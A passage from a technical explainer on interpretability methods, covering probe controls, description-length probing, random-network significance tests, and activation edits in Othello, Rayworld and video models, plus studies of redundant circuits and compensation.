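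A control task must also preserve any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a language model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks the link between individual states and their labels. The study scores each probe by the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

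### How much work the probe has to do

Accuracy doesn't show how large a probe had to be, or how many examples it needed. Voita and Titov include both by treating the probe as a way of compressing labels. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$, but only Alice has the labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With $K$ equally likely labels and no probe, this takes $n\log_2 K$ bits. If they already share a probe, it takes

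$$-\sum_{i=1}^n \log_2 p(y_i\mid h_i),$$

which is small if the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities. The *minimum description length* also has to include the cost of giving Bob the probe, and Voita and Titov estimate the total in two ways.

The *variational code* charges for the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution $\alpha$ over possible weights, and training produces a narrower distribution $\beta$. The total is

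$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i\mid h_i)}\right] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha).$$

The sum is the expected code length of the labels. The KL term measures how far $\beta$ is from $\alpha$, and so how precisely Alice has to specify the weights $\theta$.

The *online code* never sends the weights. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the end:

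$$t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels, and a probe guesses until it has seen ten examples, then gives each correct label a probability of 0.9. The first ten labels take 10 bits to encode and the other 90 take about 0.15 bits each, for a total of about 24. If a second probe needs 50 examples to become that good, the total is about 58 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needs more labeled examples to get there.

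In one experiment, accuracy and description length ranked real and random tags in opposite orders. On ELMo's embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on the random tags of the control task. The random tags were easier because they depend only on the word, while real tags sometimes depend on its context. But the variational code needed 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. On the first layer above the embeddings, the gap was wider, with 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On the embeddings, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

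Voita and Titov repeated the comparison between real and random tags on the embeddings with ten probe designs. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real ones. Description length also shows a larger difference between trained and random networks than accuracy does. For parts of speech, random layers provided 68% of the trained layer's improvement in accuracy over the embeddings, but only 41% of its improvement in compression under the online code and 59% under the variational code.

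A short code doesn't show that the network computed the factor, because the raw input may allow an equally short one. The code's length also depends on the set of candidate probes. *Pareto Probing* (2020) warns that a probe's accuracy and simplicity are both easy to game when reported alone, and recommends reporting the trade-off between them.

### Comparison with many random networks

A single random network may score unusually high or low by chance, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical test that uses many random networks. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions they tested.

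The test needs a null model, a comparison system that lacks the mechanism in question. Take $B$ copies of the network with different random weights, train a probe on each, and record its score. Then

$$p = \frac{1+\#\{\text{random networks that score at least as high as the trained one}\}}{B+1}.$$

The reasoning is the same as in the relabelling test for copied images. If the trained network were another random one, its score would be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of all $B+1$ networks. With $B=20$ and no random network scoring as high, $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$. If one of the 20 scores as high, $p$ rises to $2/21 \approx 0.095$. With $B=100$, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/101 \approx 0.0099$. The test does not require retraining the original network.

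*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three published kinds of probing result, with 100 random networks each time.

The first experiment looks for sentiment in the activations of BERT, an older language model, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. It averages the activations over each sentence and trains a linear probe to predict whether the review is positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained network clearly beat random guessing, but the test showed no significant difference between any layer and the random networks.

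The second example tests whether parts of speech can be read from BERT's activations on 500 sentences, using a separate linear probe for each layer. All layers look informative when compared with always guessing the most common tag. Only the middle layers scored significantly higher than the random networks, and their margin over those networks was much smaller than their margin over guessing.

**Places.** The third uses Pythia-160m, a small language model, and a dataset of place names that earlier researchers used to look for a map of the world inside language models. A linear probe predicts latitude and longitude from the activations for each name. Here, the random networks keep Pythia's trained embeddings, and only the layers above them are random. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers but rose slightly after the trained ones.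 By the last few layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

BERT may still contain information about sentiment despite these results. Even a random network gives "awful" and "excellent" different vectors, and averaging over a sentence preserves some trace of its words, so a probe can learn which traces go with positive reviews. The trained network can contain the same information and more, but the test only measures whether sentiment is easier to read from it than from a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly explains that much of the information about parts of speech is available in the embeddings and survives random layers.

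A non-significant result is also weak evidence that trained and random networks are equally good. In the sentiment experiment, the trained network's advantage grew clearly in the later layers but never became significant. A larger set of sentences might have given a different result.

The choice of null model determines what the test measures. In the BERT experiments, the null model's weights were all random, including the embeddings, so the test covers everything that BERT learned. The null model in the Pythia experiment includes the geographical information that the embeddings gained from training, so the test covers only what the later layers add. The paper also suggests using partially trained networks or random rotations of the activations. A rotation would be useless as a null model for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can learn the rotated directions and get the same score.

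### Encoded information that the network doesn't use

None of these controls shows whether the network uses the factor. To test this, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a dataset of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they selected about 70,000 in which the main verbs were all in the past tense. Because tense never varies in these pairs, distinguishing past from present cannot help a network trained only on them. For comparison, they trained the same type of network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

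They then trained probes to tell past from present in new sentences. For one LSTM design, the probe scored 82.8% on the network trained only on past tense and 82.9% on the comparison network, where guessing would give 50%. The results were similar when they fixed whether the subject or object was singular. The probes could not have relied on memorised verbs or nouns, because their training data did not contain the relevant words from the test sentences.

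Much of the information about tense came from the word embeddings, which were pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings in a related experiment, the probe's accuracy for this LSTM design fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random embeddings, probes did about equally well on past-tense and mixed-tense networks, and better than chance on both.

A simpler experiment by Ravichander and colleagues used strings of letters instead of natural language. The network's task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted a *c* after the first letter in half of the strings, chosen at random. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could tell from the activations whether a string contained one, with accuracy considerably above chance. Networks with fewer activations encoded it less well,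 which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain irrelevant information. A probe can therefore find a factor that the network doesn't need for its task. The experiment doesn't show that training put the *c* in the activations, because an untrained LSTM might also preserve a trace of it.

Someone who plans to train a new classifier on a network's activations only needs to know what they encode, whether or not the original network uses it. But a claim about the network's own mechanism also requires evidence that the network uses that information. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that failing to find a factor can be more meaningful than finding it, because a network is unlikely to rely on a factor that isn't in its activations. A negative result still depends on the probe, since a linear one would miss the factor in the Othello example above.

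### What a probe can show about training

A probe that beats every baseline can support a claim about training. If a factor is easier to read from a trained network than from its input or from random networks, and the probe did not merely memorise the labels, that is good evidence that training made the factor easier to read. Belinkov similarly concludes that controls support relative claims, such as that one representation makes a property easier to extract than another, but that absolute claims about the quality of a representation remain difficult.

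There is also some evidence that easily readable factors tend to matter to a model's predictions. Belinkov cites a study by Lovering and colleagues in which models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when probes could extract it with a short description length. A strong probe result is therefore a reasonable way to choose which factors to test further. Further testing is still needed because, in other experiments Belinkov cites, removing an easily readable property from the activations did not greatly harm the model's performance.

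Random networks are also a weak comparison because they lack everything that training can produce, not just the factor. A trained network might beat them by encoding something correlated with the factor. In the version of Othello without flipping, for example, the rule for placing discs forces every game into the same checkerboard pattern, so any disc on a given square is always the same colour. A probe for colour could therefore succeed by reading which square each move filled, and training might well make that easier to read. Ruling this out requires data in which the factor and its correlate vary separately, or a comparison network, like the past-tense networks, trained on similar data in which the factor is useless.

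In the Pythia experiment, the comparison with random layers is strong evidence that training made latitude and longitude easier to read. But the probe's score would be the same even if Pythia did not use that information to predict the next word.

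## Changing a factor inside the model and checking the output

To find out whether Pythia uses latitude to predict words, an experimenter can change the latitude inside the model and see whether the predicted words change to match.

The experimenter alters the model's activations but keeps the input the same, so any change in the output comes from that alteration. A change alone is weak evidence that the model has learned a mechanism, because random noise in the activations would also change the output. The experimenter therefore has to predict the new output, such as the legal moves on an altered Othello board.

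### Four ways to change a factor

Suppose a tiny Othello network has only two activations. The first is 1 if the disc on E6 belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second contains everything else. In one game, the activations are (1, 0.3).

Removing the factor gives (0, 0.3). Elazar and colleagues (2021) called this approach amnesic probing. If the network predicts just as well afterwards, it was not relying on the factor. In a real network, a factor rarely has an activation to itself, so the experimenter trains a linear probe with weights $w$ and subtracts the part of the activations that lies along $w$:

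$$z' = z - \frac{w\cdot z}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The probe's score $w\cdot z'$ is now always zero, but a new probe may find the factor along another direction. The experimenter therefore repeats the procedure until new probes do no better than chance. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied video encoders, which turn a video into activations without generating a new video. They had to remove roughly 40 to 50 directions before probes could no longer identify which way a ball was moving. Removing a factor can show that the network's predictions depend on it, but not that the network would respond correctly to a different value.

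In steering, the experimenter gives the factor a different value by moving the activations along the probe's direction, here to (−1, 0.3), and checks whether the network now treats E6 as the opponent's.

In an interchange, the new value comes from another input. Suppose E6 belongs to the opponent in a second game, with activations (−1, 0.8). Copying the first activation into the first game gives (−1, 0.3). The experimenter doesn't need a probe to choose the value, but does need to know which part to copy. Copying both activations would also transfer everything else about the second game. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, learns which part of the activations to exchange.

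The last method uses a simulator, an ordinary program that stores the board explicitly and applies the rules. The experimenter changes E6 in the program. A separately trained network then converts the whole altered board into activations, such as (−0.9, 0.4), which replace the model's original ones.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues made the first edits of this kind in Othello-GPT. They used a non-linear probe to read the board from the network's activations, then adjusted those activations in small steps to bring the probe's reading closer to an altered board. The network's predictions shifted towards the legal moves on the altered board, even when no real game could reach that board.

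Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler method by labelling each disc "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes could then read the board from the network's activations, and adding a vector to those activations was enough to change the represented board. The labels matter because a linear probe can't convert between a disc's colour and its owner when the player to move varies, as in the earlier E6 example. Representing discs as "mine" and "theirs" is also useful to the network because a single rule for legal moves then works for both players.

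Brodjian and colleagues report that Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found these edits ineffective in late layers and in networks with few layers, even though probes could read the board accurately there. A late layer can still contain the board after the network has finished using it.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of two games to see how the networks handle conflicting rules. In the NoMidFlip variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line, so the game differs from standard Othello only when a player traps at least three discs in a row. In the DelFlank variant, trapped discs disappear, and a player can move next to any disc of their own colour.

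To change a square, Chawla and colleagues added the probe's vector for the new state at all eight layers. They then counted illegal moves among the network's top predictions and legal moves missing from them. Editing the board in one game with probes trained on the other worked almost as well as using the game's own probes. This held even for standard Othello and DelFlank, whose probe directions were only moderately similar. The network therefore seems to represent the board in largely the same way for both games.

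Some lists of moves are legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced the network's choice between the two sets of rules to a short path through its fourth and fifth layers. They steered this path on lists of moves that were legal in both games, then measured how the network divided probability between next moves legal only in standard Othello and those legal only in NoMidFlip. The standard Othello moves received 48% of this probability before steering, 68% after steering towards standard Othello, and 1% after steering towards NoMidFlip. Steering a similar component in the fifth layer as a control had no effect. Unlike the earlier edits, which changed only the board, these changed which rules the network applied.

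The best layer for intervening depended on the games. When the mixture contained standard Othello and DelFlank, steering worked in the second and third layers but had essentially no effect in the fifth. An experimenter who tested only the fifth layer might have concluded that the network could not be switched between games. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence until other layers have been tried.

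### An edited simulator as the answer key

Brodjian and colleagues compare edits to a generative model with the same edits to a simulator. The simulator has a state $s_t$, such as a board, and the model has activations $z_t$. They change the simulator's state to a target $s_t^*$, produce matching activations $z_t^*$ by some method, and check the model's next prediction against the simulator's next output. Every network is a transformer with the same design, eight blocks and about 25 million weights, to isolate the effect of the environment.

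The experiments use four versions of Othello, which combine two placement rules with flipping turned on or off. One placement rule is the standard one, and the other allows any square next to a disc of the player's own colour, including diagonally. With this simpler rule, a move flips only 0.27 discs on average. Each edit changes the colour of one disc after 20 moves of a real game, and the test includes only edits that change which moves are legal.

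The other environment, Rayworld, is closer to video. Two discs move at constant velocity across a flat, wedge-shaped area, and an observer at the narrow end sends out 128 rays. A ray returns 0.8 if it hits the bright disc first, 0.4 if it hits the dim one first and 0 if it hits neither, so each frame is a row of 128 numbers. The frame doesn't show distance directly, but a closer disc covers more rays. The simulator's state consists of eight numbers that give each disc's position and velocity. An edit moves one disc to a random place without changing its velocity.

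Brodjian and colleagues test three editors. *Pseudoinverse injection* steers along a linear probe, $Wz+b$:

$$z_t^* = z_t + \alpha W^+\big(s_t^* - (Wz_t+b)\big).$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the target and what the probe currently reads. The matrix $W^+$, the pseudoinverse of $W$, converts it into the smallest change in the activations that would produce it. If $\alpha=1$ and the probe's directions are independent, then $WW^+$ is the identity matrix, so

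$$Wz_t^*+b = (Wz_t+b) + s_t^* - (Wz_t+b) = s_t^*.$$

The probe is then certain to read the target state, whatever happens to the network's output.

*Gradient steering*, the method of Li and colleagues, uses a non-linear probe $f$. It takes 100 small steps that reduce the error $\mathcal L$ between the probe's reading and the target, and repeats this at every later layer:

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - \eta\,\nabla_{z_t}\mathcal L\big(f(z_t), s_t^*\big).$$

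The *inverse map* runs in the opposite direction from a probe. A small network $g$ learns to predict activations from the simulator's state, and its output overwrites the activations at one layer:

$$z_t^* = g(s_t^*).$$

The probes and the inverse map learn only from ordinary pairs of states and activations. This training data doesn't include the output that an edit should produce, so they can't learn to force that output.

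### Scoring an edit

An edit can move one disc correctly and ruin the rest of the picture, so Brodjian and colleagues use two scores. The *Edit Index* covers only the rays that the edit should change or, in Othello, the squares whose legality it should change. Let $d_{\text{new}}$ be the root-mean-square distance from the edited prediction to the simulator's output after the edit, and $d_{\text{old}}$ the distance to its output without the edit. Then

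$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}}.$$

It is +1 if the prediction matches the edited world exactly and −1 if it matches the unedited one. *Edit Fidelity* covers the whole output. Let $D_{\text{edit}}$ be the distance from the edited prediction to the edited world, and $D_{\text{none}}$ the distance from the model's original prediction to the edited world:

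$$\text{Edit Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{edit}}}{D_{\text{none}}}.$$

A perfect edit scores 1, and an edit that is no better than doing nothing scores 0.

For example, suppose there are four rays. Without the edit, the next frame would be (0.8, 0, 0, 0.4), which the model predicts perfectly. With the edit, the next frame would be (0, 0.8, 0, 0.4), but the model predicts (0.2, 0.6, 0, 0.4). On each of the first two rays, this prediction differs by 0.2 from the frame with the edit and by 0.6 from the frame without it, so the Edit Index is 0.4/0.8 = +0.5. The Edit Fidelity is 0.75. If the edit had also raised the model's prediction for the third ray to 0.8 and lowered its prediction for the fourth to 0, the Edit Index would still be +0.5, but the Edit Fidelity would be only 0.17.

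Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if its Edit Index is at least +0.4 and its Edit Fidelity is at least 0.25. They try each editor at several layers and, if it has a step size, with different step sizes. They report the setting with the highest Edit Index among those with an Edit Fidelity of at least 0. Choosing the settings on separate test cases changed no score by more than 0.1.

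### Readable states that resist editing

The table lists each editor's Edit Index and the Probe Skill, which measures how well a linear probe reads the state. Probe Skill is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than a prediction that ignores the network. Without an edit, the Edit Index is between −0.90 and −0.98.

| Environment | Probe Skill | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
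|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, simpler placement | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Othello, simpler placement, no flipping | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, standard placement, no flipping | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.87 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.89 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |

In standard Othello, all three editors succeed, with Edit Fidelities between 0.62 and 0.72. Without flipping, the board is at least as easy to read, but all three fail. The checkerboard pattern described earlier can explain the failure with standard placement, but not with simpler placement, where the legal moves depend on colours that the squares don't determine.

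In the game with simpler placement and no flipping, the inverse map succeeded in one case. It normally learns from every stage of a game, but when Brodjian and colleagues trained it only on positions after 20 moves, it succeeded on edits made at that point, with an Edit Index of +0.86 and an Edit Fidelity of 0.75. These edits worked even though the altered boards can't occur in a legal game, so impossible positions alone don't explain the earlier failure. But the map trained at move 20 failed at moves 19 and 21, when the other player is to move. The other two editors still failed when the probes were trained only at move 20. The network does seem to use disc colours in this game, but not through a single board representation that applies throughout.

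Comparing the network with the raw input would have given a warning here. In a variant of Othello with simpler placement rules and no flipping, a linear probe reads the board from the list of moves as well as it does from the trained network. In standard Othello, Probe Skill rises from 0.79 on the moves to 0.98 on the network.

Even a large gain over a baseline doesn't guarantee that edits will work. In one Rayworld variant, each disc is brightest at its centre and fades towards its edge. A linear probe for position and velocity scored 0.62 on an untrained network and 0.96 on the trained one, but steering the trained network through the probes still failed. Pseudoinverse injection had an Edit Index of −0.09, and gradient steering had one of −0.19.

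The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. In standard Othello, the inverse map's Edit Index peaks at +0.81 after the fifth block and falls to +0.16 after the eighth, although the non-linear probe's skill rises from 0.966 to 0.976 over the same blocks. Brodjian and colleagues think the network computes the board in the early blocks and then calculates the legal moves from it. To test this, they stopped the last two blocks from using earlier moves, and the network predicted almost as well as before. Its predictions got clearly worse when they imposed the restriction from the fifth block onwards. This fits the failures in late layers that Hazineh and colleagues had found.

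### What the inverse map writes

In standard Rayworld, edits through the probes fail even though the probes can read the discs' positions. The edits do change the output, since their Edit Indices of −0.10 and −0.16 are far above the −0.93 of an unedited prediction. But the output is roughly as far from the edited frame as from the old one, and the Edit Fidelity is only 0.04. Edits through the inverse map succeed, with an Edit Index of +0.59 and an Edit Fidelity of 0.66.

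This could mean that the network uses the discs' positions and the probes found the wrong directions. Brodjian and colleagues instead think that the early layers shift the recent frames forward and the later layers refine a picture of the next frame, without forming a compact record of where the discs are. If so, the inverse map would succeed by writing a rough version of that picture.

Passing the activations from each layer straight to the network's output stage produced a rough next frame after the third block and most of the final frame after the fifth. Edits made with the inverse map begin to work well at about the same depth. Even at the layer where these edits work best, the map predicts only about a third of the variation in the activations, so much of what it misses must have little effect on the next frame.

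Memorisation doesn't explain its success. Averaging the activations from the ten training examples whose states were closest to the target, and writing those in, gave an Edit Index of only +0.33. An interchange, which runs the network on a complete history leading to the disc's new position and copies its activations, reached +0.91. The network can therefore represent the moved disc very well when it arrives at that representation through its normal computation.

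The inverse map's success is therefore weaker evidence of a mechanism than it first appears. The map takes in positions and may itself turn them into a picture, just as a complex probe may compute a factor that the network never computed. The later layers evidently use the map's output, but they would do so even if the network had never calculated a position.

The choice of variables also affects whether a probe can steer the model. In the 8-ray version, Brodjian and colleagues replaced exact positions with categories based on a disc's appearance (which rays it covers and how many). This raised the Edit Index of gradient steering from −0.07 to +0.46. Evenly spaced categories that ignored appearance raised it to between +0.35 and +0.39. Using categories therefore accounts for much of the improvement. The rest comes from matching them to appearance, as one would expect if the network works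 with something like a picture.

### Training with an unpredictable viewpoint

The network may keep only a picture because a picture is enough for its task. If so, a task that requires more should make it represent positions, just as a model of the odd-or-even clock has to track the position once someone can press the button. Brodjian and colleagues tested this by showing each Rayworld frame from a different viewpoint. The network processes a frame before it receives the next viewpoint, then has to predict the next frame using only the activations it has just formed. A picture of the next frame from one viewpoint isn't enough, because any viewpoint might come next.

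| Training with 8 rays | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed viewpoint | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| Unpredictable viewpoint, whole history available | −0.79 | −0.61 |
| Unpredictable viewpoint, only the latest state available | +0.55 | +0.42 |

Both editors met the criteria for success when the network had access to only the latest state, but failed when it could reread the whole history after receiving the viewpoint. This supports the explanation, since such a network need not compute anything until it receives the viewpoint. Showing five fixed viewpoints in every frame didn't help either, although it made positions very easy to read.

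The evidence is incomplete because Brodjian and colleagues report no network that had a fixed viewpoint but could use only its latest state. The memory restriction alone might therefore account for some of the improvement. The effect was also smaller with 128 rays. The Edit Index rose from −0.02 to +0.20 for pseudoinverse injection and from −0.10 to +0.14 for gradient steering, but neither method reached the threshold for success.

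The study, a preprint, also covers only small networks of one design, and most of its tests check a single prediction. An edit may not last beyond that prediction, because a transformer rereads its original history at the next step, whereas a simulator continues from its changed state. In 32 test cases in standard Rayworld, the inverse map's Edit Index fell from +0.61 to −0.63 after one more step, as the disc largely returned to its old path. Brodjian and colleagues made edits last by reconstructing the earlier frames to match the disc's new position. To do this they ran the disc's motion backwards, which is easy in Rayworld because the discs move in straight lines.

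### Physical factors in video models

Large video models are harder to test because nobody has a simulator for everything they can produce. Researchers instead use simple scenes, such as a rolling ball, for which they know the correct values. In the video encoders that Joseph and colleagues studied, steering along one probe direction left the ball's direction of motion more than 80° from the target. Random guesses would be 90° off on average. Steering along all the probe directions together reduced the error to below 0.5°.

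The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Joseph and colleagues measured the new direction by decoding it from the activations. Pseudoinverse injection in Rayworld shows that an edit can produce exactly the intended probe reading and still fail to produce the right frame. An encoder has no video output to check, so this experiment can show that many activation directions together control what a readout decodes, but not how a generator would move the ball.

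In another test, Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby parts of the video at the depth where direction becomes readable. Attention is how a transformer passes information between positions. In the strongest condition they compared for direction, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy at telling possible from impossible events fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy at recognising objects in still images fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%. This is good evidence that the encoder needs local attention to process motion. It is weaker evidence that the encoder uses direction as a variable, because blocking attention also removes other information about motion.

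Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, intervened on video generators. They added random noise to the output of one block at a time, in proportion to the spread of its activations, while the model generated a video:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\sigma(h)\odot\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

They then used probes to judge whether the resulting video looked less physically plausible than the one the model generated from the same starting noise without interference. In WAN-1.3B, which has 30 blocks, plausibility was easiest to read at block 22, but noise did the most damage around blocks 3 to 5. In CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, plausibility was also easiest to read in the middle or later blocks. The most sensitive blocks were early in CogVideoX-2B and both early and late in LTX-2B.

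Esmati and colleagues infer that the models establish physical structure in early blocks, although it is easiest to read in later ones. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the most readable block need not be the most important one. Noise in an early block passes through nearly all the others and can damage many things besides physics, and a plausibility probe might respond to that general damage. The noise also isn't designed to produce a specific change, such as a ball falling faster, that could be checked in the video.

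Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, tried to produce a specified outcome, making a ball roll right instead of left, in videos from Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. These diffusion models divide a video into tokens, each covering a small area for a short time. Kneifl and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the ball's direction from the activations of all the tokens. During the early, noisy part of generation, they turned each token's activations part of the way towards the probe's direction for "right".

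The experiment used only starting noise from which the ball would normally roll left, so a ball that rolled right could be attributed to the intervention. Steering towards "left", as a control, never made the ball roll right. Specifying in the text prompt that the ball rolls right worked in 30% of cases for Wan, 1.7% for CogVideoX and 4% for Open-Sora. Steering towards "right" worked more often than both the control and the prompt in all three generators, although it was least effective in Open-Sora.

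This is stronger evidence than a probe's reading, because the generated ball changed course. But the score measures only whether the ball moved to the right, so unlike Edit Fidelity, it would not reveal damage to the rest of the video. The steering vector also has a separate part for every place and moment in the video, so it could contain a rough picture of a ball moving to the right, much as the inverse map in Rayworld seems to produce a rough picture of the next frame. The experiment does not distinguish this from a change to a variable that represents direction.

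Kneifl and colleagues could not steer other physical properties. For example, a probe read the strength of gravity from Wan's activations with an $R^2$ of 0.92, but it used an average over the tokens around the ball. Adding a single vector of this kind to every token did not produce usable results, and probes that covered all the tokens separately required more examples than the researchers had. It is therefore still unknown whether these generators use gravity to determine how a ball falls.

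## Why a successful intervention can still mislead

If an edit produces the predicted output, the edited activations can control that output. The network may still rely on something else when it runs unedited, or on a second component that does the same job. The method for choosing the edit can also create the effect by itself, even in a network with random weights.

### Two pathways that do the same job

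*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a tiny network whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal components each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B.$$

Suppose $X$ is 1 half the time, and we want to find the network's *circuit*, the subset of components that carries out the behaviour. A common test is to switch off every component outside the proposed circuit, here by setting it to 0, and compare the output with the whole network's. The circuit {A} passes, because $Y = A = X$ when $B$ is off. The circuits {B} and {A, B} pass too. Only the empty circuit fails, since it outputs 0 even when $X$ is 1.

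Choosing the smallest circuit that passes doesn't help, because it rules out {A, B}, the only complete description of the network, and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

Removing one component at a time from the whole network is misleading in the opposite way. Removing only $A$ or only $B$ leaves the output unchanged, so neither seems to matter, but removing both makes the output always 0.

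Setting a component directly to 1 distinguishes the candidate circuits. If a circuit is correct, changing components outside it has no effect on the output. When $A$ is set to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever $X$ is, but the circuit {B} still predicts $Y = X$, which is wrong whenever $X$ is 0. The table gives each circuit's share of wrong predictions.

| Circuit | No intervention | $A$ set to 1 | $B$ set to 1 |
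|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| {B} | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These interventions are interchanges, because 1 is the value that $A$ or $B$ would have if the input were 1.

### Components that compensate for damage

Both copies in this example are always active. A network can also contain a backup that becomes active only after damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe a minimal version with input $u$ and output $y = x + f(x,u)$. The first component normally computes $x = u$, and the backup computes

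$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u,\\ u & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

While the first component works, the backup adds nothing. If an experimenter sets $x$ to 0, the backup adds $u$, and the output doesn't change.

McGrath and colleagues found a partial version of this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named person plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is the layer's own contribution to the score of the model's preferred next word, with all other layers held fixed. For the *total effect*, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, let the later layers react, and recorded how far the score fell. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because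 damage to one layer should spread to later ones.

The later layers were compensating. In one example, replacing the output of the attention layer at depth 18 made the attention layer at depth 20 contribute substantially more. Late feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, often lower the score of the preferred word, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score, so an ablation there would show only about 30% of the layer's contribution.

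The name "hydra effect", which refers to new heads growing when one is cut off, describes only part of the response. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. Almost all of the response at that layer came from feed-forward layers that lowered the score less, not from other attention layers.

The cause is unknown. Earlier researchers had suspected dropout, because it favors networks that still work when some of their units are removed, but this model was trained without dropout.

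Compensation weakens one of the inferences behind amnesic probing. If a network predicts just as well after an experimenter removes a factor, it may never have relied on the factor, or it may have relied on it and then recovered. The experimenter can distinguish these cases by measuring how later layers change, but not from the final output.

### How many explanations pass the tests

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether redundancy is rare and whether standard tests usually leave one explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

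In their first search, they ran every possible part of the network as if it were a complete network, and kept the parts, or circuits, that computed XOR without error. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every unit as a logic gate. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

A single unit can have several interpretations because someone has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if the cutoff is between 0 and 1, and AND if it is between 1 and 2.

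The second search began with algorithms for XOR, which can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under every interchange. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

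They repeated both searches with different random starting weights and different numbers of units per hidden layer:

| Units per hidden layer | Median explanations, starting from circuits | Median explanations, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one in the second. The figures in the first column are lower bounds, because these repeats covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates.

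Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Joining any of these to all the earlier layers gives a circuit for the full network, so it has at least that many.

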